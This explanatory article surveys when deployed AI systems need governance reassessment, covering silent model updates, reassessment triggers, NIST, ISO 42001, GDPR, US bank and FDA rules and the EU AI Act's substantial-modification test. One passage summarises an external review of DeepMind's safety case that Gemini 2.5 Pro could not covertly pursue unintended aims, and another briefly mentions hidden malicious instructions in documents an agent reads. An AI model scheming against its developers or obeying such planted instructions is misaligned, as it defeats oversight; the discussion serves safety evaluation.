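# When to reassess the governance of a deployed AI system

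## What does it mean to reassess a deployed AI system?

Reassessing a deployed AI system means reviewing whether it may stay in use, and on what conditions, after an event puts the grounds for its approval in doubt. Before an organisation deploys a system, someone in it usually has to approve the deployment, often with conditions, based on test results, who will use the system and for what, and the safeguards around it. Those grounds may no longer hold if the supplier changes the model, the sales team signs customers in another country, reviewers leave, or the system does harm that nobody had thought likely.

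Both providers and deployers make these decisions. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work or service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long separated the two decisions for ordinary government computer systems. Under its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the official responsible for developing a common system issues an "authorization to operate", and the official at each site that installs it issues an "authorization to use", accepting the risk of running it there. This division applies fairly well to AI. A provider can vouch for the model and its built-in filters, but the deployer is better placed to know who is using the system and what depends on its answers.

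### The baseline

An approval's baseline is the record of the system, uses, users, places, risks and safeguards on which it rests. The record matters because a claim that a system is fit to deploy covers only a bounded combination of version, task, environment, authority and evidence, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other physical AI systems, explains. The survey adds that such a claim "can lapse without an obvious failure". A robot may still work properly when the reason for trusting it no longer holds.

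Aviation has a strict version of this rule. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how it works under DO-330, the standard for software tools used in certifying aircraft software. If the tool, its version, its requirements and its environment are all unchanged, the earlier qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent to keep the qualification. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, and an impact analysis determines how much of the earlier work remains valid. The significance of a change depends on whether it affects the link between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives, not on its size.

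Zietsman wants the same default for the documents that govern AI systems, so that they lapse unless someone shows that they still hold. The analogy with aviation is weak in one respect, because it is harder to show that two settings are equivalent when the same input can produce different outputs on different days. Aviation standard-setters concede that their main software standard does not fit systems whose behaviour is statistical.

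A usable baseline needs enough detail for a later reader to tell whether anything has changed. It should name the model snapshot, meaning one fixed version of the model, because many deployers call a model through an alias, a product name that the supplier points at whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. All nine expose dated or versioned identifiers, but only five document an identifier that a customer can pin to one snapshot, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently means. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed available from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

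Even when a deployer uses a named snapshot, the supplier can change the system's behaviour without touching the model's weights, by altering the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words), safety classifiers, document retrieval, tools or routing. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the supplier does not disclose and tie to a named version and date. None of the nine companies published information that would let an outsider check whether the model on offer is the one in the safety evaluation. This finding rests on public documents scored by one person, with the evidence audited by a co-author, so it shows what outsiders can verify, not how often the two models differ. A deployer can partly compensate by storing its own test results with the version name, so that it can rerun the tests later and compare.

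The next items are the intended purpose (the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies for the system), the users, the countries and the data that the system may reach. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires part of this from providers of systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text requires the technical documentation to give the intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and its relation to earlier versions, and the other hardware and software with which the system interacts.

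*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates why these entries need to be precise. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the weights alone or also the memory, tools and guardrails around them, or whether "internal deployment" meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Without clear boundaries, nobody can tell when the deployment has moved outside them, and the case "degrades silently", as the reviewers put it. The reviewers were also unsure whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had meant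 it as exploratory research, which softens the criticism somewhat.

The remaining entries are safeguards, staffing and accepted risks. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a deployment record for AI agents that sets out permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts, data and tools the agent can use, the actions that need approval, and the conditions for escalating a case or revoking permission. An accountable person also has to accept whatever risk remains. The method is untested, but it makes sense to record accepted risks because reviewers can then check whether an incident is the kind of error the approver expected and accepted. Staffing belongs in the record because a human check works only while people have time to do it.

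### A support agent in Ireland

A fictional firm sells a customer-support agent to other businesses. The firm is the provider. Each business is a tenant, meaning that it shares the service with other businesses while the firm keeps their data separate. Each tenant is also a deployer, because it offers the agent to its own customers. The firm's baseline is short.

| Entry | What the firm approved |
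|---|---|
| Version and components | One named model snapshot, a system prompt, search over the tenant's help pages, a refund tool |
| Intended purpose | Answering support questions and issuing refunds |
| Users | Adult customers of the tenants |
| Country | Ireland |
| Data access | Only the records of the tenant whose customer is asking |
| Safeguards | A person approves every refund over €100 |
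| Staffing | Five reviewers, handling 40 flagged cases an hour at six minutes each |
| Accepted risks | Some wrong answers; some mistaken refunds of €100 or less |

The approval depends on an easily missed assumption in the staffing entry, that fewer than 50 cases will arrive each hour. Five reviewers have 300 minutes of working time an hour, and each case takes six minutes, so they could handle at most 50 cases with no pause at all. Forty cases an hour take 240 of those minutes, which keeps the reviewers busy 80 per cent of the time.

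### Monitoring, responding, reporting, reassessing

Organisations do several things after deployment that people confuse with reassessment, the broadest of which is monitoring. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses "monitoring" for any measurement of a system that is in at least partial working use. It groups these measurements by subject: whether the functions still work, whether the infrastructure keeps the service running, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects. Someone still has to decide how to respond to the results.

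Incident response means dealing with an immediate problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the steps in order: stabilise the situation and protect people, preserve evidence, find the technical and organisational causes, correct them, and check the correction before the system returns to service. Incident reporting means informing an outside body, usually because a law requires it. Laws define a reportable "serious incident" differently, so the same event may have to be reported in one country but not in another. Reassessment means checking whether the grounds for approving the system still hold.

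Suppose the support agent shows a shopper an order that belongs to another tenant's customer. Monitoring detects the unusual database query. As incident response, engineers cut off the agent's access to order records, save the logs and repair the query. If the order included a name and address, data-protection law may require the firm to report the disclosure. But the approver had relied on the separation of tenants' data, and that separation failed. Repairing one query does not show that the other queries are free of the same flaw, or that the firm should have trusted that safeguard in the first place, so the firm needs reassessment as well as the other three activities.

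Other events need only one of incident response, monitoring and reassessment. If a help page goes offline and an engineer restores it within ten minutes, incident response is enough. If replies get slightly slower but stay within the agreed limit, the firm can keep monitoring. If the sales director proposes offering the agent in Spain, the firm needs a reassessment before going ahead because the baseline covers only Ireland, even though nothing has broken, there is nobody to notify and every reading is normal. A firm that starts reassessments only from its incident queue would miss this proposal.

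The weak point seems to be deciding what to do about a monitoring result. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops in 2025 with more than 250 participants. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detects an anomaly. Their open questions include "What criteria should trigger a re-evaluation?" Workshop remarks suggest where plans lack detail, but they don't show how many organisations have no plan.

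What is missing is a trigger: an event or measured value, defined in advance, that requires someone to decide whether to reassess. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* specifies what each monitored condition needs in order to lead anywhere:

- the assumption that it tests
- the signal, and how often the signal updates
- the threshold or rule that marks the assumption as lost
- the response and its deadline
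- the person or body with authority to confirm or resolve the event

Meeting a trigger obliges somebody to decide, and the decision may be that the approval stands.

### What a trigger puts in doubt

Published lists of events that trigger reassessment tend to be long and varied. NIST's includes new threats, new business requirements, supply-chain changes and breached thresholds. Such a list is easier to use when the events are sorted by which part of the approval they put in doubt, because the reviewer can then see which evidence to re-examine.

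| In doubt | Typical triggers | What to look at again |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A new model, prompt, tool or data source; a silent update | Test results from the old version |
| Its setting | A new country, customer group or task | Whether the tests covered these people and uses |
| Its safeguards | A bypassed approval, a failed filter, too few reviewers | Whether the control works, and what harm it was holding back |
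| The estimate of harm | An incident, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not), a new threat, faulty evidence | The risks that the approver accepted |

*AI-GRACE* describes a fictional bank whose payment assistant starts to read bills from a new source. The bank must recheck where the bills come from, whether they could carry hidden malicious instructions, and how the change affects privacy. It can reuse its evidence on how customers approve payments, as long as the payment path hasn't changed.

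Some events fall into more than one row. The leaked order above puts both a safeguard and the estimate of harm in doubt. Other events involve no change at all. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that can be suspended or revoked on four grounds: material incidents, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, changes beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from regulators. Under this scheme, a system could run as its approver intended and still lose its approval because a test proves faulty or a regulator tightens a limit. A trigger list limited to changes would miss both cases. The arrival of a new authorising official, which is on NIST's list, fits no row. The risk is the same, but the person who accepted it has left, so the successor must read the file and either accept the risk or set new terms.

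Most changes should not lead to a full review. NIST counts a change as significant only if it is likely to have a substantive effect on a system's security or privacy, and expects organisations to handle most other changes through monitoring. The EU AI Act sets its own threshold, "substantial modification", which means an unplanned change after release that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. During a review, the organisation may temporarily restrict, roll back or suspend the system.

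### Events and dates

A review can also start because a date has arrived. NIST calls these reviews time-driven, and adds event-driven reviews to them without replacing them.

When a system is reviewed once a year, a change that comes at a random time waits six months on average, and nearly twelve at worst, before anyone considers it. Fast development makes the wait riskier. DeepMind's safety case was meant to cover the model's "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that the company would spend those months building the abilities whose absence the argument relied on, because a model that understands its situation and plans well is also more useful.

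Event triggers also fail when nobody detects the event, as with a silent update that no dashboard is designed to show, or when nobody imagined the event and so nobody wrote a trigger for it. Slow decline can also stay below every threshold. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of operators who have to step in more and more often, which can mean that the margin of safety is shrinking even though no single intervention counts as a failure. An incident log with few or no entries is weak evidence of safety by itself, because it may reflect light use, careful operators, patchy reporting or luck. Cuneo and colleagues give it weight only where the organisation's detection could have revealed a failure.

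Scheduled reviews and monitoring can therefore each catch what the other misses, and how often to schedule a review depends on how much the monitoring is likely to miss. NIST applies this reasoning to authorisations, which may need no expiry date if continuous monitoring is comprehensive. Without such monitoring, the official can set a maximum period. Zietsman proposes that the governing document state the events that end its validity, the interval after which it needs review even if none of those events occurs, and the person who must start that review. How long the interval should be for an AI system is unsettled. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe were still asking what the right cadence is, and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

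## How do risk standards, bank supervisors and medical regulators define the moment to reassess?

Written rules give little guidance on how often to review a system, and most let the organisation choose which events trigger a review. They differ in what event starts a reassessment, who judges whether it has happened, what the organisation must then redo, and whether anyone can enforce the rule. General AI standards cover almost any change but are voluntary. US bank supervisors loosened their guidance in April 2026. Medical-device regulation is the most definite, because a manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance which changes need no new review.

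### General standards and data-protection law

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), which is separate from its framework for government computer systems, calls on organisations to plan "ongoing monitoring and periodic review" and to decide who does the work and how often. The accompanying Playbook suggests that organisations also write down their change-management requirements and tie regular impact assessments to how often they update a system. A team that releases a new version every week would therefore assess more often than one that releases once a year.

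None of these provisions specifies an event that obliges an organisation to reassess. The Playbook instead contains questions such as "How much distributional shift or model drift from baseline performance is acceptable?" An organisation that answered with a number would have a trigger, but it would choose the number itself and nobody outside would check it. NIST is now revising the framework, so these provisions may change.

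ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes closer to a rule. An organisation that follows it must repeat its AI risk assessment, and a separate assessment of the system's impact on people and society, at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed. A proposal alone, such as the support-agent firm's idea of selling in Spain, can therefore trigger both assessments. The standard does not define "significant", so the firm would have to. If the firm wants a certificate, an outside auditor checks whether it followed its own procedure. Adoption is voluntary, though a customer can require it in a contract.

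The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, is legally binding. It requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under Article 35(11), the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must later review "where necessary" whether the processing still matches the assessment, and must do so at least when the risk changes. The trigger is a change in risk, so it covers a support agent whose code stays the same while shoppers begin to tell it about their illnesses. A breach of Article 35 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The review is fairly modest, since the controller must compare its practice with the existing assessment but is not expressly required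 to carry out a new one.

The controller may also have difficulty noticing that the risk has changed. Each tenant of the support agent is probably the controller of its own shoppers' data, while the firm only processes the data on the tenant's behalf. If the firm switches to a new model that repeats more personal details in its replies, the duty to review falls on the tenants, who may not know about the switch. The GDPR obliges the firm to help tenants with their assessments, but tenants are unlikely to ask for help unless they know the model has changed.

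*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* is a training text, without legal force, for engineers whose AI systems use personal data. It recommends scheduled audits after deployment because updates and drifting data can introduce new biases. It also describes an event that lists of reassessment triggers tend to omit, in which a person asks for their data to be erased and the developers find that the model has memorised it.

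### A list of triggers for criminal-justice agencies

The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, has written an assessment framework for agencies that use AI in criminal justice. Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) recommends a yearly reassessment of "substantial-risk" systems, plus "a new, full assessment" as soon as any of these events occurs:

- an update changes the system's core functions, learning process or decision logic
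- the agency applies the system to a new use or population
- the system behaves unexpectedly, makes systematic errors or performs worse
- someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem
- relevant laws, policies or human-rights conditions shift

Under the appendix, if a system moves into a higher risk class, the agency should immediately start to meet that class's requirements, and if it moves into the prohibited class, the agency should stop using it at once. An AI feature that a supplier adds to an older product counts as a new deployment. A police department whose records software gains an automatic summary tool in a routine upgrade would therefore have to assess the tool from scratch, even if it bought the software years ago.

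This is far more specific than NIST or ISO, but it has two weaknesses. It assigns the new assessment to the vendor, which has a financial interest in the result. Some entries are also so broad that they would trigger reassessment constantly. A chatbot that drafts reports will behave unexpectedly most days, and no agency could commission a full assessment each time, so someone would end up deciding which surprises matter.

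The framework is not law. The Council advises agencies to negotiate monitoring and assessment duties into their vendor contracts, or at least to discuss with vendors how to handle triggers and access to data. An agency presumably has the most leverage before it signs.

### Banks and the end of the 2011 guidance

Older descriptions of US banking rules are now misleading. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from decisions that rely on a faulty or misused model. The guidance called on banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes by checking that the changed model was sound and worked as expected. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that banks and their service providers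 relied heavily on the 2011 guidance. NIST's Playbook still lists it as a reference.

The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded it, along with the handbook that examiners had used to apply it.

The Federal Reserve's replacement guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not expressly require banks to revalidate a model after a material change. It uses "materiality" to describe models rather than changes. A model's materiality depends on its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business rests on its output. The bank judges this itself and may deem some models immaterial. When and how thoroughly it validates a model depends on several factors, including the frequency and scope of changes. If performance departs meaningfully from expectations,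 banks "generally consider" whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

Suppose a bank retrains the model it uses to approve car loans and starts using it for boat loans too. Under the 2011 guidance, validation was supposed to follow once the bank had classed the retraining as material. Under the 2026 guidance, the bank weighs the extent of the retraining against the model's importance and decides how much validation to do. For the boat loans, sound practice "involves considering additional analysis" and reviewing the existing controls. The bank judges the significance of the retraining under both versions, but the 2026 guidance no longer attaches a definite consequence to that judgement.

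The new text also has less force. The agencies write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices caused by poor model risk management. A supervisor who objected to the retrained loan model would therefore need to show that the bank's practice was unsafe or illegal, not just that it missed a validation. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

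There is a reasonable case for the change, because revalidating minor models takes time away from more important ones, such as those that approve mortgages. The old guidance gave no method for sorting models by risk, according to Protiviti (2026), a consultancy, while the new guidance matches effort to a model's complexity, materiality and extent of use. In 2025 the OCC had to clarify that its guidance did not require small community banks to validate models every year, which suggests that some had read it that way.

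Two parts of the new guidance would suit AI systems generally. Monitoring covers changes in the bank's products, clients and markets as well as changes in the model, so an unchanged model can still come up for review. And if a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. This reference calls such a step an interim measure.

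### Generative AI in banks

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls under their own governance. They said they would soon ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

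The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order, so the framework is not limited to AI more capable than people. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, and the OCC expects to update it regularly.

Under the OCC's framework, as summarised in Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use of AI before deployment and again when material changes occur. After a material change, it may also record again what the system is for, who can invoke it, which data and actions it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. It may revisit privacy when the model, supplier, data or purpose changes. The framework uses "may" throughout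 and creates no enforceable requirement. It may still influence practice, because a bank that cannot answer an examiner's question about its last model change is in an awkward position.

The OCC suggests classifying risk by the consequences of failure and the authority a system holds, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, allowing the support agent to issue larger refunds could deserve more attention than moving it to a newer model.

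The framework guides only the OCC's own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. A bank's choice of regulator therefore affects which questions it is asked about its AI.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

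The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews changes to medical devices after the manufacturer proposes them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency generally requires a further submission to change a device already on the market. Depending on the device, this is a supplement to its premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices, or a new 510(k), which shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This process suits products that seldom change, such as hip implants, better than software that its maker could improve every few months.

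In 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make planned changes to a medical device without a new submission. The manufacturer describes the changes when it first applies for authorisation, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be.

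The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. One example is the plan for Fibresolve, software that reads chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised version 1 with a change plan in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to version 2. Some of its authors work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

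The plan's **description of modifications** must identify the types of change the manufacturer may make. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air the patient can breathe out). The software combines the two networks' outputs.

The **modification protocol** fixes the methods and pass marks before anyone sees the results. IMVARIA had to keep the patients used for training separate from those used for testing, and version 2 had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30 per cent and specificity above 80 per cent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software does not flag. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, which meant ruling out a drop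 of 10 percentage points or more on either measure.

The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 per cent because version 2 found three more of the patients with the disease. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was −1.2 to +9.1 points. Version 2 passed on sensitivity because even the low end of that interval is well above a 10-point loss. Specificity rose by 1.4 points (interval −0.5 to +3.7) and also passed.

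In the **impact assessment**, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. One risk for Fibresolve is that some patients have no breathing test on file. The company kept version 1 as a fallback for them, and 29 of the 300 test patients needed it.

The results indicate that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but they do not show that it is better, because the intervals for both differences include zero. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases in patients whose lungs still worked well. The scans came from patients enrolled between 2005 and 2018, so reusing them allows a fair comparison between versions but cannot show how well either works in today's patients.

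A 10-point margin can let through a small real decline, so it also matters which earlier version an update is compared with. If three successive updates each lost four points of sensitivity and the company compared each one only with its predecessor, all three might pass while the device lost 12 points overall. Comparing every update with the version that the FDA first authorised would expose the loss. Here version 1 was both the predecessor and the authorised version, so the two comparisons were the same.

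### A change outside the plan

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues mention later work in which a Fibresolve classifier predicted mortality across many scarring and inflammatory lung diseases. If IMVARIA wanted to sell the software for that purpose, it might need to change very little code. But it would have to show that the predictions match how long patients live, and seek a new authorisation for that use. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists new patient populations and most changes that need new clinical data among those unsuited to a predetermined change control plan.

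As with aviation software tools, the size of a change does not by itself determine whether reassessment is needed. A second neural network and three new inputs went ahead without a new submission because the FDA had already reviewed that kind of change, but a new use of nearly the same software would need one. Fixes for safety problems and recalls are also on The FDA Group's list, so a manufacturer should not expect a plan to cover its response to a device that has harmed someone. For less obvious cases, the guidance includes a decision flowchart and worked scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

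### Few devices have a plan

Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72 per cent of those plans reported all four elements that the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users.

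*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher figure for 2024, 16.7 per cent (28 of 168 devices). The difference is probably partly due to which devices each team counted, since 794 devices over three years averages about 265 a year, well above 168. In both counts, at least five in six devices had no plan.

It is unclear why so few manufacturers use these plans. They are optional, although an FDA official quoted in RAPS's *Experts* said that they can reduce the need for supplemental applications. Dabek and colleagues concluded that unidentified barriers remain. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after it reaches the market, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation. Many devices may therefore not change, so low use of the plans does not necessarily mean that the FDA is reviewing updates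 one by one.

A locked model can still get worse if hospitals buy new scanners or begin to treat different patients. Change plans do not address this, because they cover only the manufacturer's changes to the device. The FDA's adverse event database does not help much either, since, as *AEGIS* points out, gradual decline is not a reportable event. The bank guidance is better because it makes changes in clients and markets part of routine monitoring.

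### The rules compared

| Rule | What event counts | Who judges | What to redo | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI framework | Dates and changes that the organisation chooses | The organisation | Whatever its own policy requires | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Planned dates and significant changes | The organisation; an auditor checks the procedure if it seeks a certificate | Risk and impact assessments | Only through a contract or certificate |
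| GDPR Article 35(11) | At least a change in risk | The controller, subject to the data-protection authority | A comparison of practice with the impact assessment | Yes, with fines |
| Council on Criminal Justice | A yearly date (substantial-risk systems) and five listed events | The agency and its vendor | A full assessment | Only through a contract |
| US bank guidance, April 2026 | No fixed event; scope of changes, poor performance and new uses all bear on it | The bank | As much validation as the bank thinks the model warrants | No |
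| OCC framework, November 2026 | Material changes | The bank, with questions from examiners | The assessment of that use | No |
| FDA change plans | A significant change outside the plan | The manufacturer, against a plan that the FDA has reviewed | A new submission; for changes inside the plan, the agreed tests | Yes, though having a plan is optional |

### Who decides what is significant?

Most of these rules depend on a word such as "significant" or "material", and most let the organisation that would pay for the reassessment make the first decision about whether a change qualifies. That organisation has a reason to judge changes minor, because a reassessment costs money, delays a release and may lead to the product's withdrawal. Medicine has the same problem when a device has no change plan, since the manufacturer has to decide whether a change is significant enough to submit. It is hard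 to know how much these incentives distort decisions, because the rules do not require organisations to publish how often they judged a change to be minor.

An honest provider can also misjudge whether a change is material. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) defines a change as "materially relevant" if it matters to whether people are justified in relying on the system in a particular setting. A doctor who has used a diagnostic tool for a year learns where it tends to fail. If an update leaves the tool's overall accuracy unchanged but moves its errors to different patients, the provider's dashboard may show nothing unusual, while the doctor now trusts the tool in the wrong cases. The provider may not know enough about the doctor's work to see that the change is material.

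The usual objection to a fixed list of reassessment triggers, that it would miss new kinds of change, is largely right. The Council on Criminal Justice's list is one of the more detailed, but it omits shortages of human reviewers and bypassed approvals, so either would prompt a reassessment only after the system's behaviour or performance had suffered. A list can also prompt too many reassessments. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that telling users about every update would overload them, and having to reassess every update would overload reviewers too.

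The bank agencies' decision to leave generative AI out of their April guidance has drawn both criticism and support. One American Banker article complains that the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. Another replies that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework and that banks' existing duties still apply. That explains why the agencies avoided a detailed list, but not why a bank should be the only judge of its own changes.

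A rule can be worded flexibly and still give people other than those who want the change a say in the decision. The bank guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing to get the model changed. An FDA plan addresses the manufacturer's incentive to approve its own updates by setting the terms in advance. The manufacturer still decides whether an update fits the plan, but it wrote the plan, and the FDA reviewed it, before either knew which answer would be convenient.

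An organisation with no regulator can borrow from both. The support-agent firm could list the changes that always trigger a reassessment, such as a new model snapshot, tool or data source, and add a general clause for anything else likely to alter which refunds the agent issues or whose records it reads. Anyone who decides that a change falls under neither would record why, and someone outside the product team could overrule them. If thirty changes in a row are logged as "minor", the next scheduled review should start with those.

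## Which changes to a system require a new assessment under EU law?

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. This assessment checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Other systems do not need one. CV-sorting software is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Answering shoppers' questions and issuing refunds are not high-risk uses, so the support-agent firm could replace its model without a conformity assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

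### The definition

The definition is in Article 3(23), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces. A change is a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- it happens after the system's release
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system

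A change of purpose can require a new assessment even if the software stays the same. The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The word "affects" is broad enough to cover a change that makes a recruitment tool more accurate as well as one that makes it less accurate. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further and calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, giving a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples. Recitals guide interpretation but are not legally binding. Read literally, this one could require a new assessment for nearly every release.

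*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues against such a broad reading because providers might stop improving their systems to avoid the paperwork. It argues instead for a narrower one, in which routine updates would normally fall outside the definition. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series, and companies that constantly update software would benefit from the narrower reading. The argument is still fair, because a provider that delays fixing a biased model to avoid an assessment leaves people exposed to the bias.

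### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this kind of learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". For example, a system might adjust itself to users' feedback within limits that the provider has already assessed.

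A new version that engineers train separately and then install does not obviously fit that description. It can still be exempt from a new assessment, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns by itself.

These planned changes often have no outside reviewer, unlike the change plans for medical devices that the FDA reviews. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, do their own conformity assessment. Biometric systems are the exception and may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a government has designated. A recruitment vendor therefore writes its own list of planned changes, decides whether the list is good enough, and later decides whether an update fits it. A national market surveillance authority can dispute these decisions only after the vendor has made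 them.

Recital 128 suggests that the provider must have assessed the changes as well as predetermined them. An entry saying that the vendor "will update the model from time to time" would probably not be enough, because it would cover almost every update without showing that the vendor had assessed any of them. An entry as specific as an FDA plan would be more convincing.

CERRE points out that providers face a trade-off when choosing the scope of the initial assessment. A broad assessment costs more at the start but allows more updates later. A narrow one is cheaper for the provider but leaves its customers less room to adapt the system before they need an assessment of their own.

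### What the provider has to redo

The Act takes the idea of substantial modification from EU product-safety law. The Commission's *Blue Guide* of 2022, a non-binding handbook on that law, treats a modified product as new under three conditions, which CERRE summarises:

- the modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee
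- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased
- someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service

The *Blue Guide* treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Its test for a new product is narrower than the AI Act's because it requires a new hazard or a greater risk. Changing the operating system without changing the risk would not create a new product under the *Blue Guide*, but Recital 128 of the AI Act gives a change of operating system as an example of a change that can require a new assessment.

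After a substantial modification, the whole system counts as new, but under the *Blue Guide* the provider need not repeat tests or write new documents for aspects that the modification leaves unaffected. For example, if a recruitment vendor adds a tool that reads scanned certificates, it must test the tool and any ranking that uses the results. It can reuse its existing evidence on how it encrypts stored CVs.

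This rule probably saves less work when the model itself changes. A separate module may affect only one function, but retraining a neural network can alter any of its outputs. The vendor would have to rerun many of the old tests to show that nothing had changed.

### A recruitment tool

CERRE considers the case of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for screening job applications. The tool's conformity assessment covers one purpose, ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on, and adds a feature that recommends candidates based on video recordings.

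CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not anticipate them. Promotion is a new use, and the new data and the video feature may each change the tool's performance and risks. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions, it could also fall under the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces, and a new assessment would not make it legal.

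The paper then varies the case so that only one thing changes at a time, and leaves the answers open.

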